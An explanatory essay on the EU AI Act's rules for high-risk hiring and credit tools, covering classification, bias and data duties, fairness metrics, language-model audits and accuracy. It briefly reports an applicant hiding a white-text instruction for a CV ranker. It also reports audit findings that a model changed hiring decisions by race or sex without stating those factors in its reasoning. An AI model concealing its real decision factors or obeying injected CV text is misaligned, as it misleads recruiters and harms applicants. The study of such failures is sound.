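Annex III covers AI used to recruit or select people, in particular to target job advertisements, filter applications and evaluate candidates. It also covers AI used for decisions on working terms, promotion and dismissal, for allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, and for monitoring and evaluating workers.

The European Commission justifies this by arguing that employers have power over applicants, because they know far more about the vacancy and the labour market, and that a hiring decision has a lasting effect on someone's career. The Act's preamble adds that such tools can perpetuate past discrimination, for example against women, disabled people or certain age groups.

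The European Commission interprets employment broadly to include freelancers and people who find work through platforms, so a website that ranks self-employed tradespeople for customers is covered. A tool does not have to make the final choice to be covered, as long as it appreciably influences that choice. One example in the Commission's draft is a background checker that labels applicants low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but in high-volume hiring the employer may drop applicants marked "high risk" before anyone opens their files.

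A system that picks which social media users see a job advertisement can also be high-risk, because people who never see the vacancy can't apply. Placing the same advertisement on a nursing website to reach nurses is not a listed use.

For people already in work, an AI system is high-risk only if its effect on them is significant. Refusing a request for leave or substantially changing someone's regular hours is significant, but fixing the time of a lunch break within a shift is not. A system that marks a training course counts as high-risk if promotion depends on the result.

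Whether a job-matching tool is high-risk can depend on who controls it. An AI system that an employment agency uses to suggest vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk, but an app that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies isn't, because the employer has no control over it. Either tool could steer women towards lower-paid jobs. The Commission's distinction is still defensible, since a jobseeker can drop a bad app more easily than an agency, but they will only do so if they notice the problem.

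### Credit

Annex III also lists systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. According to the Act's preamble, these scores can determine access to money, housing, electricity and telephone contracts, and can perpetuate discrimination. The rule applies to a credit bureau that sells scores to lenders and to a bank that builds its own model. The bank is then both provider and deployer.

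The credit-scoring entry covers only natural persons, so a system that assesses companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk. The European Commission's draft also excludes the assessment of an owner who guarantees a company's loan, on the grounds that the company is the main beneficiary. It also excludes the scoring of a small-business owner whose firm has no separate legal identity, provided the system uses only business data. This second exclusion is hard to reconcile with the same passage of the draft, which counts sole traders as natural persons. A self-employed hairdresser lives on the business's earnings, and an owner who guarantees a company's loan may lose their home if the company fails. Both have much the same interest in an accurate score as someone applying for a personal loan.

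Annex III expressly exempts AI used to detect financial fraud, so a bank's system for spotting stolen cards or forged payslips is not high-risk under the credit rule. The reason may be that banks have to stop fraud quickly and cannot explain their methods too openly without helping fraudsters. The preamble describes a narrower exception, covering fraud detection provided for by EU law, so the exact limits are open to dispute. The preamble also exempts systems that calculate how much capital banks and insurers must hold.

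The fraud exception matters to customers because a false alarm can do as much damage as a bad credit score. If a fraud detector wrongly flags a genuine payslip, the bank may refuse the loan, and the applicant doesn't have the protections that come with a high-risk system, though data protection law still applies. But a lender should not be able to use the exception to hide a credit score. If a single system checks the payslip and also predicts whether the applicant will repay, the prediction is still a listed use.

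### The exception for minor tasks

Many tools in the listed areas do only clerical work, and the Article 6(3) exception lets their providers treat them as not high-risk. A tool qualifies on any one of four grounds:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of a completed human activity, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
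- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. An example is a tool that looks for anomalies in a teacher's marking.
- It performs a task that prepares for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim.

The exception covers tools that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It has four grounds, all of which the European Commission interprets narrowly. Software that files documents performs a procedural task, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" does not. Providing background information can count as preparation, but not making a recommendation on the individual case. The law firm Osborne Clarke thinks the exception could be narrower than many providers expect. But once a system meets one of the grounds, its provider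 does not have to show separately that it is safe, and the Commission accepts that some risk may remain.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the grounds for an exception. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or economic situation. Simply sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. Consumer credit scoring almost always involves profiling, so it rarely qualifies for the exception.

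A hiring tool can be high-risk because it profiles people other than the applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool checks an ongoing recruitment for deviations from earlier hiring patterns. That check could fall under the exception, but the tool is high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews.

A provider that relies on the exception must write down its reasoning before selling the system, show it to an authority on request and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form, so providers still enter the ground they rely on but no longer summarize why it applies or list the member states where they offer the system. The European Union argues that the shorter form is more proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. But it saves providers little work, since they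 still have to write the full assessment, and it makes weak justifications harder for outsiders to spot.

### Three tools in the recruiter's office

The supermarket chain's CV ranker is clearly high-risk, unless it benefits from the transitional rule for older systems. It is an AI system because it infers scores from applications. It is not part of a regulated product, but filtering applications and evaluating candidates are listed uses. The software company can't avoid the classification by arguing that the ranking only prepares for the recruiter's decision, because a ranking is itself an evaluation and predicting how well people would do a job is profiling. The tool is high-risk even if the recruiter is free to ignore the ranking.

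Suppose the supermarket buys a tool that compares calendars, proposes interview times and sends reminders. The European Commission considers that such a scheduler falls under the listed use for recruitment, but accepts that it performs a narrow procedural task. So its provider must document and register it but need not meet the high-risk requirements. Those requirements would apply if the scheduler also decided who gets an interview.

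The scheduler can still harm someone. In the Commission's example, it also handles requests for sign language interpreters, and if it loses a deaf applicant's request, the interview may go badly for reasons unrelated to the job. Disability discrimination law may help the applicant afterwards, but the Act does not require the provider to test for this kind of error beforehand.

The hardest case is a general chatbot that a recruiter asks to pick the best candidate from ten CVs. The chatbot does much the same job as the ranker, but its provider may never have mentioned recruitment. In paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission considers everything the provider publishes, including instructions, contracts, usage policies and sales material. If the provider presents the chatbot as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses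 as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as comparing CVs surely is. The chatbot is then high-risk. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertisements show a recruiter using the chatbot.

Business groups say the Commission's draft guidelines leave legal uncertainties and risk classifying too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*). They have a point, since a capable chatbot can perform dozens of the uses in Annex III, and few providers could meet the requirements for each. But if the Commission accepted any disclaimer of high-risk use, providers could sell a hiring tool under another name. The draft at least gives providers a clear way to avoid the classification, which is to exclude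 high-risk uses in specific terms and keep their marketing consistent with those exclusions.

If the provider properly excludes recruitment, the chatbot is not high-risk when it reaches the supermarket. Under Article 25, however, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The supermarket clearly does this if it builds the chatbot into its hiring process to rank CVs. It is less clear whether a recruiter who pastes in CVs on one occasion changes the system's purpose or just misuses it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

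The supermarket would struggle to meet a provider's duties because it knows little about how the chatbot works. The European Union amended Article 25 so that the original provider must normally supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. So the same exclusion that keeps the chatbot out of the high-risk tier also leaves the supermarket without help. The supermarket's sensible choice is to stop using the chatbot to assess applicants, so the exclusion may work as a deterrent, but it does nothing for applicants the supermarket has already rejected.

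### Systems already on the market

Finally, a system is exempt from the high-risk requirements if even one unit in its model line was lawfully sold before those requirements apply. The exemption covers the whole line, including units sold afterwards, until the design changes significantly.

This approach comes from product law and suits lifts better than software. A lift design may stay the same for a decade, but the company behind the CV ranker may retrain it every month or replace its underlying language model. The European Union is not entirely consistent about how much change is allowed. The amended Article 111 ends the exemption after "significant changes" to the design, while Recital 39 says that units may stay on sale as long as the design "remains unchanged". The Act's original preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which it defines partly as a change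 that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment. Older systems never had such an assessment, so there is nothing to compare the change with on that point.

The exemption spares providers the cost of reworking products designed under earlier law. It also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major changes, including ones that would make the tool fairer or more accurate. Two applicants could face equally risky CV-ranking tools in 2029 but have different protections because one provider made its first sale a week earlier.

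### How well the sorting works

The draft guidelines settle many borderline cases with worked examples, but Annex III needs so much explanation that its chapter alone takes up more than 140 pages. The European Commission makes a mistake in one example, where it exempts a tool that organises CVs as a "narrow procedural task" but cites the ground for preparatory tasks, though the tool would be exempt on either ground. How often systems are misclassified in practice will be unknown until providers have to classify them and authorities check many of them.

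Critics object that providers have an interest in finding their own systems harmless. To counter this, the Act lets authorities demand the written assessment, evaluate the system themselves and order the provider to comply. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements. The European Commission encourages customers to check the database before they buy, which gives honest providers some commercial advantage.

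These checks work best against providers that openly rely on the exception. A provider that decides its system has no listed use does not have to register it or write an assessment. An authority may then learn of the system only from a complaint, and an applicant who never finds out that a chatbot compared the CVs is unlikely to complain. The gap is largest for general-purpose tools, whose purpose is most open to argument.

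The other main objection is that a fixed list will miss new harms. The European Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses or change the conditions for the exception by delegated act, a quicker procedure in which the Parliament and the Council have three months to object. The list can therefore adapt fairly well to new kinds of hiring or credit tools. But under Article 7, the Commission can add a use only if it falls within the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. A text-based companion chatbot that makes lonely adults dependent on it does not fit any of those areas, so the Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to make it high-risk.

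## Bias and the rules on data

The provider of a hiring or credit tool that counts as high-risk must check the data used to develop it for bias. The Act doesn't define "bias". Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, uses a definition the Commission gave in 2021, under which a biased system makes the same kind of error repeatedly and so treats some group unfairly.

### How models come to treat groups differently

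Bias often starts in records of past decisions. If the CV company trains its ranker on applications to supermarkets that mostly hired men for warehouse work, the model will give high scores to whatever those men's CVs had in common. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives an example from credit: redlining, or refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, often because of the residents' race. A model trained on the resulting loan records may raise a lender's overall profit while turning down creditworthy applicants from minorities.

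Some groups also appear too rarely in the data. A bank with few immigrant customers has few examples of how immigrants repay, so its model will probably predict their behaviour less well. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily close the gap. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites research on credit by Fuster and colleagues, who found that machine learning can improve predictions overall and still widen the differences between racial groups, because the gains are uneven.

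Deleting sex or ethnicity from the data often fails to prevent bias, because a model can pick up the same patterns from other details that act as proxies. A postcode can indicate ethnicity, and a year's gap in a CV can indicate motherhood.

A biased model can also distort the data used to train the next one. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If its model wrongly refuses applicants from one district, the bank never collects the evidence that would prove the model wrong. Hiring works the same way, because the people a company hires become the examples of good applicants in its later training data.

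### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 covers the training data that a model learns from, the validation data that developers use to adjust it, and the testing data for the final check. Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, all three must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The system's intended purpose sets the standard for these qualities, and the data must also take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. A system that ranks job applicants for German warehouses would probably not meet these requirements if its developer had trained it only on CVs from American offices.

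Providers also need procedures for choosing, collecting, labelling and cleaning data, and for stating what they assume the data measure. That last duty is useful in hiring, because a provider that has to write down its assumptions may notice that records of past hires show whom managers picked rather than who would have done the job well.

The provider must then examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law forbids. It must take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The CV company might add applications from women who did well in warehouses, or give more weight to the ones it already has. The Act sets no limit on how much bias may remain. Under Article 9, which covers risk management, the remaining risk only has to be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider usually makes that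 judgement itself.

Article 15 adds a duty to reduce feedback loops, but only for systems that keep learning after they reach the market. A bank that freezes its model and trains a new one every year may fall outside that duty. Article 10 still applies to the new model's data, and it singles out cases where a system's outputs influence later inputs.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

A provider usually needs to know which applicants belong to an ethnic minority to find out whether its ranker marks them down. EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process data on ethnicity and other "special categories", which include religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on that list, so checking for sex or age bias is legally easier.

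The 2026 amendment moved the exception for bias checks from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Under the European Union's text, a provider of a high-risk system may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, on six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
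- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the provider controls and documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

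The conditions are strict because the same data could be used to discriminate. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024), which discusses the earlier version of the rule, gives the example of a company that collects sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment, then uses it for something else. That second use would breach both the AI Act and data protection law.

Article 4a also extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the extension in principle, because a system not listed as high-risk can also harm people through bias. But the Commission's draft had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary", so they asked for the stricter wording back, and the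 legislature restored it.

The EDPB and EDPS also warned that the word "may" left it unclear whether companies outside the high-risk tier would have a duty to look for bias. Under the final text, they have no such duty. This spares small firms a difficult task, but a company that suspects a problem has some reason not to look, since a documented finding could later count against it.

The ban on sharing could cause trouble for the CV company, which builds the model but has no applicants of its own. The supermarket has the applicants, but it apparently can't pass on ethnicity data it collected for a bias check. The duty to delete is good for privacy, but the company may have to collect the data again after the next major update.

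### Three measures that conflict

Even with perfect data on everyone's ethnicity, a provider has to decide what counts as equal treatment. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines several measures of fairness, three of which matter most here. The versions below are for a bank that refuses a loan to everyone its model flags as a likely defaulter.

- **Equal selection rates:** the bank refuses the same share of each group.
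- **Equal error rates:** the bank refuses the same share of good payers in each group (the false positive rate, FPR) and accepts the same share of defaulters (the false negative rate, FNR).
- **Equal predictive value:** among the people whom the model flags, the same share in each group would really have defaulted (the positive predictive value, PPV).

Each definition of fairness sounds reasonable. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 10% of group A and 20% of group B would default. In both groups, the model misses 40% of the defaulters, and half of the people it flags would have defaulted.

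| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 100 | 200 |
| Applicants who would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Defaulters whom the bank refuses | 60 | 120 |
| Good payers whom the bank refuses | 60 | 120 |
| Refusals as a share of all applicants | 12% | 24% |
| Defaulters as a share of refusals (PPV) | 50% | 50% |
| Refusals as a share of good payers (FPR) | 6.7% | 15% |

The model has equal predictive value, so flagged applicants are equally likely to default in both groups. But a reliable payer in group B is more than twice as likely to be turned down as one in group A.

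This isn't a flaw that better engineering can easily remove. Let p be the share of a group that would default. The model correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Dividing the wrongly flagged people by the share of good payers, 1 − p, gives Chouldechova's relation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Group A's false positive rate is 0.1/0.9 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.6, or 6.7%. Group B's is 0.2/0.8 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.6, or 15%. If two groups have different default rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags a good payer.

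The bank could equalise the false positive rates by refusing another 75 good payers in group A, which would help nobody. It could equalise the selection rates by lending to 120 of the people it now refuses in group B. If it picked them at random, about 60 would default, which would cost the bank money and could leave those borrowers with debts they can't pay.

Chouldechova derived the relation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct, and they were compatible because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white ones.

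Critics of equal error rates argue that a gap in false positive rates is weak evidence of a biased model. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that the rate depends heavily on who is in the group. If another 800 very safe borrowers from group B applied and the bank accepted them all, the group's false positive rate would halve to 7.5%, although the bank would still refuse the same 120 good payers. This is a strong argument against treating the gap as proof of discrimination, but it does little for those 120 people, especially if group B's higher default rate comes from past discrimination in pay or housing.

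The Act doesn't say which measure a provider should use, and European standards on bias may not settle the choice either. Meding warns of "fairness hacking", in which a developer picks whichever measure makes its system look fair. The bank could easily do this with the "four-fifths rule", an American rule of thumb for hiring under which a group's success rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. The bank accepts 76% of group B and 88% of group A, a ratio of 86%, so it would pass despite refusing group B twice as often. Article 9 makes this somewhat harder by requiring providers to test against measures and thresholds defined in advance, but providers still choose them.

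### What audits of language models have found

Many hiring tools now run on large language models. Researchers audit these models much as economists test employers, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a name or another sign of identity.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked commercial and open models to decide which applicants to interview, and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. Any gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

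Removing names would not have solved the problem. When Karvonen and Marks took the names out but mentioned a college, the models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but it never gave either as a factor in its written reasoning. The researchers reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by editing the model's internal representations of race and gender, but customers of a commercial model don't normally have the access needed to do this.

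The direction of bias has changed over time. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan found that three models for matching CVs to jobs favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases, according to the literature review in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). Gao and colleagues compared 14 models from 2023 to 2026, each on 24,024 pairs of applicants with distinctively Black and White names. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, invited White candidates 2.12 points more often. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points. Results for sex were similar, with the later models favouring women by up to 5.8 points or showing no gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or sex.

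Other audits from 2026 still find a disadvantage for women. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions for different combinations of gender and ethnic group. On average, the models' estimates were between 0.98% and 2.82% higher for the male version. Part of the gap came from adjectives such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. In a smaller test with identical adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gao and colleagues, since a model could invite more women to interviews and still suggest paying them less.

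The wording of the job advert can also affect candidates' scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that, in tests of six models that anyone can download, adverts that stressed assertiveness lowered women's scores, and adverts with subtly exclusionary language lowered non-White candidates' scores. Karvonen and Marks found bias in the opposite direction. One likely reason for the difference is that the models in the 2026 study were given an explicit label for the candidate's group. The study identifies this label as the main cause of the gaps, and real CVs seldom include one.

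Two studies of mortgages also disagree. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small open models two versions of real American loan applications. One version kept the original neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to minorities, and the other replaced it with a nearby, mostly White neighbourhood of similar income. The applicant's finances were the same in both. Across 8,373 pairs, three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York.

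The fourth model, Mistral 7B, refused both versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it cited the vague reason "Other" in 51.3% of refusals, compared with 7.7% for the White versions. An auditor who looked only at refusal rates would have missed this difference. Applicants refused for "Other" have no specific claim to dispute, such as one about their debts.

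Instructions against bias had mixed effects. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

By contrast, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found no racial gap in decisions on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model doesn't fully explain the different results. Developers may have trained their models to disregard names but not neighbourhoods. The prompts also differed. Those in the neighbourhood study stated the share of minority residents and gave no credit scores, which, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that the models still represented race internally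 despite the equal decisions, and conclude that testing outputs alone is not enough.

Most of these audits use American names, job adverts or neighbourhoods, so they are weak evidence of how a model would treat, say, a Turkish applicant in Germany. They also test models without the human reviewers who may catch a bias or add to it. But they show that a provider can learn little from a single test, because the result can change with the model, the prompt, how identity is signalled and the decision being made.

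### Why good data is not enough

A system can meet Article 10 and still discriminate. In the loan example, the bank's records could be complete, representative and free of errors, and the model would still refuse more than twice the share of good payers in group B.

Meding mainly criticizes Article 10 for regulating a system's input data rather than its outputs. The Act directly addresses biased outputs only in the rule on feedback loops. Other parts of the Act weaken this criticism, because providers must identify risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, and must test the system before selling it. Their technical documentation must also describe the metrics they used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". A careful provider will therefore test outputs for bias, but the Act does not set a standard that the results must meet.

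Bias can also enter after a model has learned from its original data. Gao and colleagues suggest that the shift towards Black and female candidates came from the later training in which developers try to make models behave well. If so, examining past hiring records would not reveal it. Examining those records would also miss the gaps that appeared when Karvonen and Marks added a company description to the prompt. The supermarket may add its own description after the CV company has finished testing.

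A company that builds on another firm's model may not be able to see the training data at all. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank's developers and compliance staff on a hypothetical recruitment system that uses an outside language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The company that provides the finished system is responsible for meeting the rules, but it may lack the technical information to prove compliance. Even with an open model, whose workings anyone can inspect, it is hard to tell why the model gave a particular score.

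It is also unclear how much of Article 10 applies to a company that only writes prompts for someone else's model. If developing a system involves no model training, only the testing data must meet the article's requirements. The company could argue that it trains nothing. An authority could reply that the system still depends on a trained model, and that the company's reading would exempt the training data, which matter most.

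The amended Article 25 helps somewhat by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This also applies to suppliers of open-source general-purpose models, although other open-source components are exempt. How much a small recruitment company can obtain from a large AI developer will depend partly on its bargaining power.

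The company can still run paired tests like those in the audits, which don't require access to the training data. But real-world results for small groups are hard to interpret. If ten people from a minority apply and the tool shortlists three, shortlisting one more would raise the rate from 30% to 40%. Ferrara shows that standard checks with fixed thresholds often raise false alarms about small groups and miss real differences in large ones, and proposes statistical tests that account for group size.

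### Equality law still applies to the outcome

The best reply to these criticisms is that the AI Act doesn't have to prevent discrimination on its own. Other EU laws already ban direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as sex or ethnicity. They also ban indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts people with such a trait at a disadvantage. As *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains, indirect discrimination depends on a practice's effects, not on anyone's intentions. A Dutch article, *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), adds that an organisation is responsible even if it didn't realise its AI system was discriminating. So the supermarket could not defend itself just by showing that the CV company had complied with Article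 10.

However, unequal results are not always unlawful. Indirect discrimination is allowed if it serves a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary, a test that *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes from the EU's Racial Equality Directive. If group B were an ethnic minority, the bank would argue that it has to limit defaults. Its case would be much weaker if another model predicted defaults equally well and refused fewer of the group's good payers.

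Accurate statistics don't always justify different treatment either. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) cites the Test-Achats case, in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums based on accurate data. The same principle could complicate attempts to correct bias. A bank could narrow the gap in error rates between groups by setting a different cut-off score for each, but it would then be treating individuals differently because of their group. Article 4a lets the bank use sensitive data to find and correct bias, but doesn't specify whether this correction is lawful.

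Equality law also has gaps. It protects only certain traits, and EU countries have harmonised it only in part. At EU level, the bans on discrimination based on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation cover work but not loans, although some national laws go further.

The biggest practical difficulty is that rejected applicants see only their own results, while detecting indirect discrimination requires comparing the results of many applicants. The provider's technical file may contain that comparison, but the Act gives authorities, not applicants, access to it.

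## Wrong and invented outputs and the duty of accuracy

A hiring tool can treat every group alike and still be wrong about many individuals. The CV ranker might misread a date and count five years of experience as one. If it runs on a language model, it might also list a diploma that isn't in the applicant's file. Such an invention is called a hallucination. It reads as fluently as a true statement, so a busy recruiter has little reason to doubt it.

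### Why language models state falsehoods

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model anyone can download, for the birthday of one of the researchers, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to two stages of training. All but one of the team worked at OpenAI.

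In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles a huge collection of documents. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary, so a model has little basis for picking the right date if a person's birthday appears in the training data once or never. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false statements after this stage is at least roughly twice its error rate at the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. This gives a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model will probably invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays, even if the data contain no errors.

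A model could avoid these errors by admitting that it doesn't know. But in the second stage, developers refine the model and compare it with its rivals on standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so it beats "I don't know", which scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting doubt and the tenth gave only partial credit.

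They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then scores, on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above 90%.

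Letting a model search the web reduces hallucinations, but the usual grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive. Kalai and colleagues argue convincingly that this grading encourages guessing, but they don't establish how much hallucination it causes, because they did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it invented less.

### What Article 15 requires

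Article 15 of the Act covers outputs such as an invented diploma. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. The Act's requirements for these systems don't use the word "hallucination", according to the consolidated text reproduced by Eduverse.

Under the Act, robustness means being as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through a backup system. Cybersecurity means protection against outsiders who tamper with the training data or craft inputs that cause mistakes, such as an applicant who hides an instruction in white text for the CV ranker.

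Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. Under Article 8, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. This is sensible up to a point, since no single percentage would suit both a CV ranker and the software that stops a lift. But the Commission only has to "encourage" the development of benchmarks, so until standards or court rulings add detail, the provider largely decides what is accurate enough.

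The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The choice of metric can change which system looks better. Suppose two tools each answer 100 questions about applicants' qualifications. One gets 90 right and 10 wrong. The other gets 85 right and 1 wrong, and marks 14 as uncertain so that a recruiter can look them up. Under the 90% threshold described above, the first tool scores 0 points and the second scores 76. A provider that declares plain accuracy would still advertise the first tool, which guesses when it is uncertain. Article 15 allows providers to use a metric that penalises wrong answers more heavily, but does not require them to.

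### What 97% accuracy means for 10,000 applicants

Suppose the CV company declares that its tool is 97% accurate, meaning that it agrees with a panel of experienced recruiters on whether an applicant is suitable. If 10,000 people apply to the supermarket and they resemble the people in the test, the tool will be wrong about roughly 300 of them. If 1,000 of the applicants are suitable, all three of these tools are 97% accurate:

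| | Suitable applicants rejected | Unsuitable applicants accepted | Share of suitable applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 30 | 270 | 3% |
| Tool B | 150 | 150 | 15% |
| Tool C | 300 | 0 | 30% |

Tool A's mistakes mostly waste the supermarket's time, because its recruiters have to interview 270 people they won't hire. Tool C's mistakes harm only applicants, and it rejects almost a third of those who could do the job. The accuracy figure is even less informative when suitable applicants are rare. If only 300 of the 10,000 were suitable, a program that rejected everyone would be 97% accurate.

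The errors may also be concentrated in a small group. If 500 applicants have foreign diplomas and half of the 300 errors concern them, the tool is wrong about 30% of that group and 1.6% of everyone else.

Article 13 fills some of these gaps. The instructions must describe foreseeable circumstances that affect the expected accuracy, such as poorly scanned CVs, and must give the system's performance for particular groups "when appropriate". A careful buyer could ask for the full table before signing. But the instructions go to the supermarket, and the applicants affected by the errors have no say in which tool it picks.

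### Average accuracy and consistent accuracy

An average also doesn't show whether a tool repeats its mistakes. If errors are random, someone who applies to ten employers using the same 97% accurate tool has a 26% chance of at least one wrong assessment, but almost no chance of ten. If the tool always gets the same CVs wrong, all ten employers will misjudge the same 300 or so people in every 10,000, and running a CV through the tool again won't reveal the problem.

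In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between these two kinds of accuracy. The Google team wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and 18 models answered each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers used the same answers to calculate how often a model would get all four variants right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. Those five models averaged 86%.

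If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would answer correctly 16 times in a row only about 61% of the time. The better result means errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

Models with similar average accuracy can differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right. Refusals to answer harmless questions explain a small part of that gap.

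These percentages can't be applied to hiring, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On families of questions that used only text, the nine best models were consistently right in 83% to 97% of cases. Human raters also made mistakes, answering about 91% of the original questions correctly with pen and paper.

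It is unclear whether the Act requires this stricter kind of consistency. "Perform consistently" in Article 15 could mean that the same CV should get the same result each time, or only that average accuracy must not decline over the years. The first reading would protect applicants better, and it fits Article 9, which requires tests to ensure that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose. But the Act doesn't expressly require providers to declare how often repeated runs give the same result.

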